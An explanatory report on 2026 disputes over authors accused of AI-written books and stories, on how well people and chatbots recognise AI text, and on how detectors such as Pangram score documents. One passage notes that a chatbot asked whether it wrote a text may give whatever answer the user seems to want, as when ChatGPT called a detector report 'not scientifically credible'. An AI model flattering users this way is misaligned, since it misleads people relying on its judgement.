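Three days later, Glorieux (2026) reported in *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel's origins* that Orélien had given up trying to document the book's origins, and that Boréal had confirmed this to the Canadian Press. Glorieux's French version, *Allégations d'IA* (2026), adds that the publisher had supported Orélien while he collected evidence.

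Orélien's failure to show his drafts counts against him to some extent, because a writer in his position who had them would normally show them. He had said that his draft dated from 2019, he had his publisher's help, and a convincing file might have saved his career. But giving up is not a confession, since people lose old files and he might simply have had enough of the campaign.

Boréal broke with Thélyson Orélien on 21 October, after gathering all the working versions of the novel and commissioning an outside analysis. *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (Nacer, 2026) quotes the key phrase, "des traces de balises d'IA dans les métadonnées" (traces of AI tags in the metadata). Metadata is information that a program stores in a file alongside the text, such as the software used or the date of a change. Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026)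 specifies that the traces were in the metadata of "certain documents".

The finding, as reported, does not identify an AI program, a date or a passage of the novel, and Reuters does not name the analyst. Boréal said, "We still cannot know in what capacity AI was used," and that it expected never to have a definitive answer.

The metadata as described support only the claim that somebody used an AI tool at some point on some of the files. Many readers will have come away with a stronger impression, because Reuters began its report by saying that Boréal had found that Orélien used AI to write the book, and Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) reported that the publisher had admitted AI was "indeed used to write" it.

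Boréal said Orélien had misled the publisher by assuring it that he had never used such tools. "This assertion has now been proven false," it said.

Snaije, however, reports that Orélien says he used AI only for research. If he told Boréal that he had never used such tools, his own statement contradicts that assurance, whatever the metadata contain. If he told Boréal about the research from the start, its complaint would be much weaker. Research might also explain the tags, for instance if he pasted a chatbot's answers into a working file. Nobody outside the dispute can tell which of these happened without seeing the files and the correspondence.

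Boréal will not reprint the novel or publish Orélien's future books. In Germany, Rowohlt cancelled an edition planned for spring 2027 because of undisclosed use of generative AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). By November most of his other foreign deals appeared to have collapsed too. The foreign cancellations should not count as independent evidence that he used AI. A foreign publisher that bought a finished book would not normally have the author's working files, so most of these publishers were probably relying on Boréal's announcement.

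### The withdrawal of Jerry Falade's book

Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of the book, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). This is the largest known sum at stake in these cases.

Falade's agents reportedly withdrew the book in late July, saying they could no longer support what they had been told. That explanation describes the agents' confidence and leaves open who wrote the book. An agent sells a manuscript partly on their own word, and repeats to editors what the author has said about himself and his work. An agent who keeps repeating statements they doubt could mislead a buyer and damage their standing with every editor they hope to sell other clients' books to. The agents could therefore have withdrawn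 the book while still thinking it quite possible that Falade had written every sentence.

The accusation was also narrower than the one against Orélien, and harder to refute, because it concerned portions of a book. A writer accused of generating a whole novel can answer with a full early draft, but a writer accused over portions has to account for those particular passages. Falade's drafts and messages are the obvious evidence to check, if they cover the passages in question and someone other than the parties examines them. The loss of the deal did not establish whether the accusation was true, and it remains unresolved.

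### Mia Ballard and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens

Mia Ballard lost her book deal for *Shy Girl* over AI use that she attributed to the acquaintance who had edited it. Her case shows how an author can be truthful about her own conduct and still lose a deal.

If that is what happened, Ballard deserves much less blame than a novelist who pasted in chapters from ChatGPT and lied about it. But the book Hachette had bought would still contain the model's sentences, regardless of who had put them there. To keep the book, Hachette would have had to find those sentences and have her replace them, while readers were already denouncing the novel.

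This is awkward for writers who hire freelance editors. An author who signs a promise about how her book was written is also promising how those editors worked, which she may not have seen.

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denies that AI had any part in writing her novel *Wild Horse Country*. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she issued a statement after her agent was said to have dropped the novel. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show she wrote it herself.

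In principle this is a better defence than Orélien's, because she says she already has the material. But it may not help her much. An agent who has ended the relationship has no duty to go through a box of notebooks, and no jury or tribunal is due to examine them. She could show the material to another agent or to a journalist. Until somebody independent has examined it, the accusation remains disputed, and it would be unfair to treat the agent's reported decision as evidence against her.

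### Winners who kept their prizes

Two short-story prizes responded to Pangram scores very differently from the Goncourt. The organisers of one, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, stood by Jamir Nazir's flagged story.

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 with "The Blue Fighter". Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the story "has all the personality of a chatbot" and that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza replied that the story is "entirely my work". The Week's *Pangram* (2026), which summarises the dispute, mentions no move to take the prize back.

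Vara's remark about personality is literary criticism. People can write dull stories too, and the Caine judges evidently did not find this one dull. Apart from that remark, the published case against Kundizeza is a detector score. The anonymous account had roughly the same kind of evidence against Orélien on 21 September.

Timing probably explains part of the difference in treatment. The Goncourt jury was still choosing among 16 books and could drop one without revoking a prize. An organiser who revokes a prize has to say publicly that the winner broke the rules, and needs a good answer if the winner asks for proof. The Academy also had the reports of plagiarism. These differences affected the consequences for the organisers and how far they trusted the writer, but the stage of judging doesn't change how likely a writer is to be innocent.

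### What publishers are deciding

The public usually argues about whether AI wrote the book. A publisher has other questions to answer, and can often answer them without determining whether AI wrote it.

One question is whether the author has broken a promise in the contract. Publishing contracts normally include warranties, in which the author promises, for example, that they wrote the work and that it infringes nobody's copyright. Anna Silman of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week, reports that publishers have been adding strict clauses on AI and using Pangram to vet manuscripts. Yaktu describes French proposals for clauses about an author's working methods and for keeping drafts and metadata. Éditions de l'Observatoire has gone further and announced a "100% human" label.

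The wording of such a clause determines what the publisher has to show. If it forbids any use of generative AI, a single generated paragraph is a breach, and using a chatbot for research might be one too. If it requires only that the work be the author's own, the publisher would have to argue about how much help is too much. Many writers told Silman that a clause relying on the honour system is too weak to stop cheats.

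Even under a strict clause, a publisher that sued to recover an advance would need to convince a court that the author had used AI, and a Pangram score might well not be enough. But most disputes need not reach court. The author may prefer to withdraw quietly rather than face a public trial, and a publisher that has not yet signed, or an agent with a right to end the arrangement, may not have to prove anything.

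Publishers also worry about copyright. In the United States, copyright protects only what a human has created, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a work needs a human author. In guidance issued in 2023, the US Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material, unless the amount is trivial, and to leave it out of their claim. French law likewise protects a work because it bears the mark of its author's personality.

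If a model wrote ten chapters of a thirty-chapter novel and the author left them unchanged, a rival could probably reprint those chapters in the United States without permission. The publisher would have paid for an exclusive right that it only partly has, and so would any film producer or foreign publisher that bought rights from it. Ordinary AI assistance creates far less of a problem. If a novelist asks a chatbot about Haitian bus routes and then writes the scene herself, she owns the copyright in it.

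The copyright worry therefore depends on how much text the model wrote. It may have influenced some of the 2026 decisions, but Boréal and Rowohlt reportedly cited a false assurance and a failure to disclose. Dishonesty is also an easier reason to defend, because Boréal could accuse Orélien of misleading it while admitting that it would never know what the AI had done.

Publishers have to trust authors because they do not watch them write. RTL's French news report on the affair is titled *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* ("Everything rests on trust with the author", 2026). The publisher of a debut novel expects to send its author to festivals, defend him in interviews and publish his next book. If it believes he lied about AI, it has reason to stop, even if the lie concerned a small amount of text.

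Publishers also have sales to consider. Silman writes that the five largest American publishers have been reluctant to make sweeping statements about AI, possibly because they are waiting to see whether readers care, especially in fantasy and science fiction. If so, they are partly judging the public's mood, and a book that causes an outcry could be cancelled on evidence that would have had no consequences for a less famous book.

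Even a false accusation can leave an agent unable to vouch for a manuscript, frighten foreign buyers and turn readers against a novel. These practical problems are more dangerous to an innocent author than the question of who wrote the book, because they are real reasons to end a deal, and the author may lose it without ever getting a hearing on the accusation.

### The cases compared

Orélien has two rows below because the Goncourt jury and Boréal decided at different times and on different evidence. Jaenada is included for contrast.

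| Writer | Trigger | Evidence beyond the score | Decision-maker | Chance to reply | Outcome | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orélien, Goncourt | Anonymous X post with Pangram screenshots | Experts' reading of the style; plagiarism in earlier work | Académie Goncourt | Four days; the jury did not wait for his file | Removed from the longlist | AI authorship disputed |
| Orélien, Boréal | The same post | AI tags in the metadata of "certain documents" | Boréal | About a month, with the publisher's support | No reprint and no future books | Some AI use corroborated, if the metadata are as described; extent disputed |
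| Falade | An editor's accusation | None made public that settles the matter | His agents, reportedly | Agents had apparently heard his account | Lost a deal worth over $2 million | Unresolved |
| Ballard | Readers' doubts, then questions from the New York Times | Her statement that a hired editor had used AI | Hachette | One day after the newspaper's approach | Book cancelled | AI use corroborated; her own use disputed |
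| Nazir | Readers citing a Pangram score of 100 per cent | None reported | Commonwealth prize organisers | No sanction to contest | Organisers stood by the story | Uncorroborated |
| Kundizeza | Pangram flag and Vara's article | None reported | Caine Prize organisers | Denied it publicly | No withdrawal reported by late October | Disputed |
| Mertens | Allegations of AI use | In her favour, the drafts and notes she says she has | Her agent, reportedly | Public statement after the reported break | Reportedly dropped | Disputed |
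| Jaenada | His own admission | The admission | Académie Goncourt | Explained himself publicly | No sanction reported by mid-November | Limited AI use corroborated |

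## How readers and editors come to suspect a text

Readers who suspect AI usually point to features that language models do overuse. But the models learned to write from human prose, so people use all of these features too.

### The signs people cite

Stock phrases are probably the best-known sign. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteers illustrate with examples from the encyclopedia, lists words such as "testament", "pivotal" and "underscores". According to the page, a model tends to produce statistically likely wording, so it often replaces an unusual fact with general praise. "Inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", though publicists wrote this way long before ChatGPT.

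Even if AI has made a phrase more common, the phrase is weak evidence about any one text. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that British politicians and journalists noticed more parliamentary speeches beginning "I rise to speak", and some blamed ChatGPT. If the phrase had become twice as common, about half of the speeches that began with it would probably have done so anyway, and nobody could tell which half from the phrase alone.

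The em dash causes the most resentment, and its defenders like to cite Emily Dickinson, who used it constantly. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026) complains that people keep telling him he sounds like AI because of a habit he picked up from William Zinsser's nonfiction guide *On Writing Well*. He argues that what matters is whether the writer used dashes before. Dupré made a similar check when she tested Jonathan Alpert's old articles. This kind of check can mislead because people also pick up habits from AI, and a writer who started using a phrase in 2024 may have been reading a lot of chatbot prose.

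Readers also look for lists of three and for sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y". Beutler Ink's *How to Spot AI Writing, According to Wikipedia*, a blog post from a communications agency, says that one triplet means little, but that a text is suspicious if every list has exactly three items. Speechwriters have long used both devices. Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people" is a triad, and Kennedy's "ask not what your country can do for you" begins a contrast. Repeated summaries also make readers suspicious, but many schools teach pupils to end an essay by restating its argument.

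A formal style with clean grammar can be enough to make readers suspect AI, and so can broken grammar. In *Have you been falsely accused of AI-generated content?*, an anonymous discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter had been told they wrote like AI and attributed this to their impeccable professional grammar. Another had published a conversation with a non-native speaker, and a Reddit user took the broken syntax as proof of AI.

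Readers who call a text "AI-generated" are sometimes complaining about its quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer. In about 4 per cent of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. Some of these reviewers used the term as shorthand for shallow or formulaic writing. Others pointed to more concrete evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. An editor who hears that a book "reads like AI" should ask which of these the reader means.

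### What Wikipedia's guide warns against

Many people use Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing as a checklist, though its introduction advises against this. The page describes patterns that editors have seen on Wikipedia, some of which may not apply elsewhere, and it warns that not all text with these patterns comes from a model. FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025) quotes a reassurance to readers from an earlier version, "No one is taking your em-dashes away".

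The guide also tells editors not to rely solely on detectors or too heavily on their own judgment. It treats the signs as pointers to more serious problems and asks editors not to fix only the wording, since that could make those problems harder to find. Only the most objective signs count towards speedy deletion under Wikipedia's rules.

As of October 2026, the most common signs in new AI-generated text on Wikipedia included Markdown (the formatting code that chatbots produce) and disclaimers about which sources were available. Neither is likely to appear in a published novel, so a reader who applies the guide to fiction has mostly signs of style to go on, and these also appear in human writing.

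### How well people can tell

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides the best evidence that some people can recognise AI-generated text. The researchers gave readers nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from a model given the same headlines. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, while five who often did so performed far better.

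Those five went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that the researchers had paraphrased or rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong only once, on an AI-generated article, so it misclassified no human-written articles.

Individually, the five were less reliable. The most careful reader wrongly flagged 2 of the 150 human-written articles, and the least careful flagged 18, including 9 of the 30 in a single batch. When the readers wrongly flagged an article, nearly a third of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

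A suspicious manuscript normally has one editor judging it rather than a panel of five. The researchers had also looked for people like their best early performer, so the result doesn't show that all frequent ChatGPT users have this skill.

Experiments published in 2026 are less encouraging. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) asked four senior researchers to judge whether 32 one-page research proposals were written by humans or AI. Models from 2025 had written 24 of them. One reviewer was right 59 per cent of the time and another 88 per cent. The reviewers often called a proposal AI-written because it looked "too clean", but the same feature could strike one reviewer as human and another as artificial. One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had already labelled two proposals as human.

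For *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each write one abstract per paper for 15 published urology papers. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, judged these and the original abstracts. They recognised only 40 per cent of Claude's abstracts as AI-written, against 57 per cent of GPT's, and agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance.

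The last column below divides the two before it. It shows how much more often readers called a text AI-written when it was.

| Readers | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who seldom used models for writing (Russell and colleagues, first 60 articles) | 57% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Five frequent users (same articles) | 93% | 3% | 28 |
| Four senior researchers (Liu and colleagues) | 79% | 28% | 2.8 |
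| Eight urologists (Hack and colleagues) | 49% | 38% | 1.3 |

With a ratio of 1.3, a urologist's suspicion is hardly evidence. The frequent users' suspicion is strong evidence, though their ratio is uncertain because it is based on one false alarm in every 30 human-written articles.

Larger studies of ordinary readers mostly agree with the rows that show poor detection. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of six models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review of 30 studies of AI-generated content, found that 17 reported no confidence that people could beat chance. The others reported accuracy between 54 and 78 per cent.

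Readers are sometimes more likely to miss AI than to accuse a person of using it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants judged posts written by people and posts altered by a model. They called the human-written posts human three times as often as AI, and identified only 43 per cent of the altered ones. An editor who has just read about a scandal may well be more suspicious.

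### Whether confident readers are right more often

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The urologists were no more accurate when they felt surer, and even at the highest level of confidence they were right only 61 per cent of the time. In the test by Russell and colleagues, the readers who were practically guessing rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, close to the frequent users' 4.4. A 2025 study of fake product reviews, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, also found no significant link between confidence and accuracy.

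Practice can help readers detect AI text if they learn when they are wrong. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had chosen correctly became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. Those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Many participants started with mistaken ideas about AI prose, such as expecting it to be stylistically rigid.

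Editors rarely find out whether their suspicions were right. An editor who quietly rejects a suspicious story, as Neil Clarke recommends, will probably never learn whether a person or AI wrote it. After a hundred such rejections, the editor may feel like an expert even though none of those guesses was ever checked.

### Two academics accused over their style

Elizabeth Wolkovich, an ecologist, submitted a paper to a journal and got back a review that called it "obviously ChatGPT". The editor vaguely agreed, finding "the writing style unusual". Wolkovich says she had not used ChatGPT for any of the manuscript. She described the episode in a February 2024 column for Nature, which Dementia Researcher reposted.

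She was unusually well placed to defend herself, because she writes in plain-text files and tracks her changes with Git, a program that records successive versions. One of her notes there reads "Another 25 mins of writing progress!" But she resented having to prove that she was not a chatbot. She pointed out that the reviewer had accused her of fraud based on an impression, and that she would never accuse a colleague of faking data without evidence. She was also dismayed that an editor could pass on such a charge and just invite a resubmission. Her column does not mention anyone at the journal examining the Git record, so the charge is formally still disputed, though the only published evidence for it is an opinion about her style.

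David Mingay says in *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?* (2026) that he and a colleague at Villa College in the Maldives submitted a paper on life skills teaching, with a statement that they had used no AI. The journal's editor replied that a detector had judged the paper to be mainly AI-written. The detector's report cited "unusually high fluency, uniformity, and consistency" and sentences too similar in length. Mingay told the editor that he had attended a Scottish grammar school in the 1970s, where teachers beat pupils who did not write fluently.

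The editor had also referred to the paper by the title of an unrelated study, so he may have tested the wrong file. He insisted that he had not, and eventually rejected the paper. Mingay does not name the journal, and its account of the events is missing.

The experience made Mingay question his habit of referring students to his university's misconduct office when he suspected them of using AI. He wondered whether one of them had received legitimate help with a language disability or had just learned to write well. He concluded that he should perhaps give up "the illusion that I can spot AI-written text" and set assignments that AI can't help with. That would spare innocent students, but journal editors can hardly do the same, since they don't assign the papers they receive.

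### Asking a chatbot whether it wrote the text

Mingay ran his paper through ChatGPT while he was arguing with the editor, and it replied that the paper was so "messy" that a person had very likely written it. Wolkovich had also considered asking ChatGPT. In May 2026, readers alleged that AI had written a story by Jamir Nazir published in Granta. The magazine asked Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for doing so.

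People who ask a chatbot whether it wrote a passage often assume that it can remember. It normally has no access to what it wrote for other users, so its answer is a guess based on style. A chatbot may also give whatever answer the user seems to want. When Mingay gave ChatGPT the detector's report, it called the analysis "not scientifically credible", which pleased him.

Chatbots have, however, become much better at guessing from style whether AI wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models the same prompt, which asked for detailed observations before a verdict. Accuracy rose from 55 per cent for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75 per cent for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Another current model, Gemini 4 Carbon, wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The paper concludes that Granta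 was just a few months early. One of its authors works for Pangram, but the results do not favour his employer, since they show general chatbots matching its product.

The choice of chatbot still matters a great deal. On a smaller sample in the same study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged about one in seven texts that people had written unaided, while Fable 5.2 misjudged none. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro classified all 32 proposals correctly, but the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed a third of the AI-written ones. An editor who casually asks whichever chatbot is open can't assume it will be as accurate as the best model given a careful prompt.

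Asking a model whether it wrote a text is still unreliable, even with the best models. When a text came from an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI model, Fable 5.2 almost always identified the company. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

### Why a reader and a detector are not two witnesses

An editor who dislikes a manuscript's style may take a high detector score as independent confirmation, although the same style may have caused both the suspicion and the score. Suppose, hypothetically, that out of 1,000 human-written manuscripts the editor would wrongly suspect 50 and the detector would wrongly flag 50. If these errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same manuscript only two or three times. If the same smooth, formal style caused all of them, both would be wrong about the same 50, which is 20 times as many as an editor who assumed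 the errors were unrelated would expect. The real overlap is presumably somewhere in between.

Detectors and human readers probably react to many of the same features. The report on Mingay's paper flagged fluent, even prose, which also makes many human readers suspicious. The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues mentioned vocabulary and sentence structure more than anything else. Readers can even learn from detectors what to notice. Emi (2025) mentions in *Pangram is the only AI detector that outperforms human experts*, a post on the company's own site, that Pangram's dashboard highlights common AI phrases. If a reader finds those phrases suspicious after seeing them highlighted, that suspicion adds no evidence beyond the detector's score.

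Consulting several chatbots has the same drawback. Desai and colleagues found that different models largely cited the same evidence when explaining their verdicts on a text. Agreement among three models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three witnesses who saw different things.

Human readers may nevertheless notice something that simple measurements miss. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. Other people then compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and picked the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54 per cent of the time, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. The effect is real but too small for an editor to base an accusation on.

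Readers can contribute much more by checking things other than style. Amazon reviewers discovered that one author didn't seem to exist, evidence that no detector could have found in the prose.

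## How detection software reaches its verdict

Most detectors follow one of two designs. The early ones measured how predictable a text was to a language model. Pangram, which figures in many of the 2026 accusations, is itself a language model trained to tell human writing from AI-generated writing. The two designs fail in different ways, so a well-known failure of one is often no evidence about the other.

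### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually one of the more likely ones. The older kind of detector runs the same calculation on a finished text to see how probable each word was. In *How does Pangram work?* (2026), Aerts gives the example "I'm going to take my dog for a …", where a model would give "walk" or "run" a high probability and "harbinger" a very low one.

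The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the words' probabilities. That mean is found by multiplying the probabilities and taking the nth root, where n is the number of words. Suppose a model gives "a" a probability of 1/2 and then "walk" another 1/2. Their product is 1/4, the square root of that is 1/2, and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely words each time. If the second word is instead "harbinger", with a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity is 100. A detector calculates the perplexity of hundreds of words and flags the text if it falls below a threshold.

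*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) states that the first GPTZero also measured "burstiness", the variation in perplexity over the course of a text. DetectGPT, a research method from 2023, makes small changes to a text and checks how much less probable it becomes. A large drop suggests that a model generated the original text.

These methods can fail because people write predictable prose too. Schnell mentions people writing in a second language, who may rely on familiar constructions, and technical fields with standard wording. In tests published with *Greyscope*, an open detector, two tools that measure predictability flagged more than half of 91 essays by non-native speakers, while three trained classifiers flagged between 1 and 10 per cent.

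Detectors that measure perplexity can mistake famous texts for AI writing. The Declaration of Independence appears thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model can predict almost every word of it, and a perplexity detector treats that predictability as a sign of AI. If JustDone also measures perplexity, this may be why it attributed most of *Twelfth Night* to AI. Accused writers often cite such errors, which are a good answer to a score from the same detector but have little bearing on a score from Pangram, which doesn't measure perplexity.

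### Training on pairs of texts

Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram, started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, before ChatGPT. Most were reviews and books. They took a sample of these documents and had language models write a "mirror" of each one, a document on the same subject and of about the same length. To mirror a student essay, for example, they asked a model to suggest a title for it and then write an essay of the same length with that title.

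Mirrors stop the classifier from relying on differences in subject or genre between the human and AI texts. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising restaurant reviews. Emi and Spero also removed openings like "Sure, here is an essay" because they would have made the AI texts too easy to identify.

Adding more random pairs stopped helping once accuracy reached about 98 per cent, because most pairs were already easy. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier on the remaining human documents and collected those it wrongly flagged. They generated a mirror for each, added both to the training set and retrained the classifier, repeating the process until it stopped improving. In their own tests on documents kept out of training, the false positive rate fell from 2.29 per cent to 0.02 per cent.

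This retraining can correct errors only on the kinds of writing the company has collected. In 2024 it had 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for this step, and Emi and Spero thought the software could probably be improved on such writing.

Aerts compares the trained classifier to a map on which similar authors lie close together. The classifier labels a new text by whether it lands among the human texts or the AI ones. Nobody told the classifier which features to use. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) describe experiments to find out what their own model responds to. They also explain that it doesn't directly use the "AI phrases" that Pangram highlights for customers, so an accuser who posts a screenshot of those highlights isn't showing why the software flagged the text.

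A classifier can also learn quirks of its training texts that have nothing to do with whether a person or a model wrote them. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 30 measurable features of style, such as vocabulary size and repetition. The detectors did very well on texts from the collection they were trained on and much worse on texts from elsewhere, and the most important features differed between collections. They had apparently learned some peculiarities of each collection along with the differences between people and models. These detectors were much simpler than Pangram, so the study doesn't show that Pangram has the same fault, but it is a reason to distrust any detector's test results on texts like those it was trained on.

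Pangram's examples of human writing are older texts, and someone who picked up a chatbot's turns of phrase in 2025 may write in a style that hardly any of them share. Aerts acknowledges that the company will have to adjust as the language changes.

### From segments to a percentage

Pangram divides a long document into segments called windows. In the version Pangram (2026) released in January, each window gets a label and a score between 0 and 1. Each window also gets a separate confidence rating of high, medium or low, according to CheckforAI's *Python package*, a guide for programmers who use the service.

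The score is supposed to measure how much AI contributed to the window. To train the model, Pangram had three commercial language models edit human-written texts, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". The company had the originals, so it could label each edited text with the amount of AI editing. A customer who submits a suspicious article has no original, so the score estimates how much the article differs from an earlier human draft that may never have existed.

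Detection software uses thresholds to turn the score into a label. The thresholds in the table below come from *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) and apply to the version released in May. The last column, based on The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, shows what users of the free service saw when the four labels were introduced.

| Score of a window | Full label | Label for free users |
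|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Human | Human |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted | Human |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted | AI-generated |
| 0.75 and above | AI | AI-generated |

The third row matters most to an accused writer. For the same text, a paying customer would have read that the writer probably had help from AI, while a free user could have posted a screenshot of a verdict that AI wrote it.

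Pangram has admitted that the boundaries between its labels are "more of an art than a science". *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) used an open version of the technology with three labels and boundaries at 0.16 and 0.63. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but in both cases somebody had to choose the boundaries, and moving one can change the label of a text that scores near it.

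The software calculates the percentage last, from the labels it has given to segments of the document. A sample result in Pangram's documentation has ten segments, of which seven are labelled AI-generated, two AI-assisted and one human. The software reports this as 70 per cent AI, 20 per cent AI-assisted and 10 per cent human, and labels the whole document "Mixed". The "70% AI" figure estimates how much of the document falls under the AI label and does not measure the software's confidence in its result.

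It also doesn't show how close the windows' scores were to the threshold. With the thresholds in the table, a document whose four windows all scored 0.76 would come out as 100 per cent AI. If they all scored 0.74, it would come out as 0 per cent AI and 100 per cent AI-assisted.

Other companies' percentages can mean other things. Originality.AI's, for example, is a level of confidence. Schnell adds that "98% AI-generated" could also be a measure of similarity, or a raw score rescaled to look like a probability. Most readers will take it to mean a 98 per cent chance that AI wrote the text, but nobody can read any of these figures that way without knowing how common AI-generated text is among the texts being checked.

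Even a perfectly accurate single score for AI editing can't show whether AI edited part of a text heavily or all of it lightly. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the overall amount of editing by multiplying its scope, or the share of the text that AI changed, by its intensity. An article scores 0.3 if AI edited half of it at an intensity of 0.6 or all of it at an intensity of 0.3. The first writer may have let a chatbot redo several paragraphs, while the second may have accepted its grammar corrections throughout, and an editor would probably want to treat them differently.

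### Texts that detectors handle badly

A short text gives a detector little evidence, so its position on Aerts's map is less precise. Pangram required at least 75 words in January 2026 and accepted 50 by July, but a paragraph that just meets the minimum can get the same "100% AI" result as a whole book.

Masrour and colleagues warn that lists, instructions, reference sections, templated writing and dense equations are more likely than other text to cause false positives. They recommend removing headers and footers before running the detector, and they prefer Word files to PDFs because extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. Someone who uploads a publisher's PDF to check a rumour is unlikely to take any of these precautions.

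When Pangram (2026) announced version 3.3, it reported a slight rise in false positives on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. The published rate was 0.17 per cent of 600 texts, which is one text, so the size of the figure means little. It also isn't obvious how a detector should classify such a text, because a person had the ideas and wrote the original sentences, but translation software produced every word that the detector checks.

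Edited text is hard to classify for a similar reason. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* found that AI editing leaves some traces but no consistent style. The word "notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in the human ones, but a second round of human editing can remove such words. Pangram itself says that repeated rounds of work by a person and a model "entangle" the two kinds of text, and that it is still working on this problem.

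Some people deliberately disguise AI-generated text, so a "human" verdict doesn't prove that a person wrote it.

Results also depend on the software version. Within five days of releasing version 3.3, Pangram changed how it divides documents of more than 450 words and then fixed a bug, which altered up to 3 per cent of its verdicts. Even a genuine screenshot may be impossible to reproduce a month later if it doesn't show the date and version number.

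### Freddie deBoer's test

A detector's verdict can depend on which part of a text someone submits. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, from July 2026, the American essayist Freddie deBoer recounts being accused of using AI for part of a year-old essay, a passage of about 300 words on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. He says that he never uses a language model to write or edit. When he ran the passage through Pangram, it returned the same result his accuser had got, 100 per cent AI with high confidence. It classified the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as 100 per cent human, also with high confidence. When he split the passage into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human too.

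At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, whoever wrote the passage, so the test doesn't depend on deBoer's word.

Pangram must have labelled the same 300 words differently when the rest of the essay was around them. The passage makes up about 6 per cent of the essay, so if Pangram had still labelled it as AI and the essay's length had only diluted the result, the whole essay should have scored about 6 per cent AI, but it scored zero.

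A founder of Pangram replied to deBoer that version 3.3 worked on segments of roughly 150 to 350 words. The passage may well have been a single segment when submitted alone. In the full essay, the boundaries could have fallen elsewhere and joined parts of it to the neighbouring paragraphs. Pangram (2025) had also explained that the software classifies each segment in the context of the longer document, so the other 4,700 words may have lowered the passage's score. With the smaller pieces, the software had less text to judge. Any of these could explain the reversals, and it isn't clear from the founder's reply which did.

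A detector can reasonably change its verdict when it has more text, because the rest of an essay is evidence about who wrote any one paragraph. Its high confidence in both verdicts is harder to excuse. deBoer found that he could produce such reversals fairly reliably by putting AI-generated text into human writing or the other way round. The confidence rating evidently accounted too little for how the user had cut the text.

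He next tested the percentage that Pangram reports. He added 71 words by ChatGPT to a 239-word paragraph he had written in 2017, so that AI had written 23 per cent of the total. Pangram reported 100 per cent AI, with high confidence. The 310-word text was short enough to fit in one segment, and Pangram gives each segment a single label. For a text of that length, the percentage was in practice a yes-or-no verdict, though it looked like a measurement. The founder agreed that this was "not ideal".

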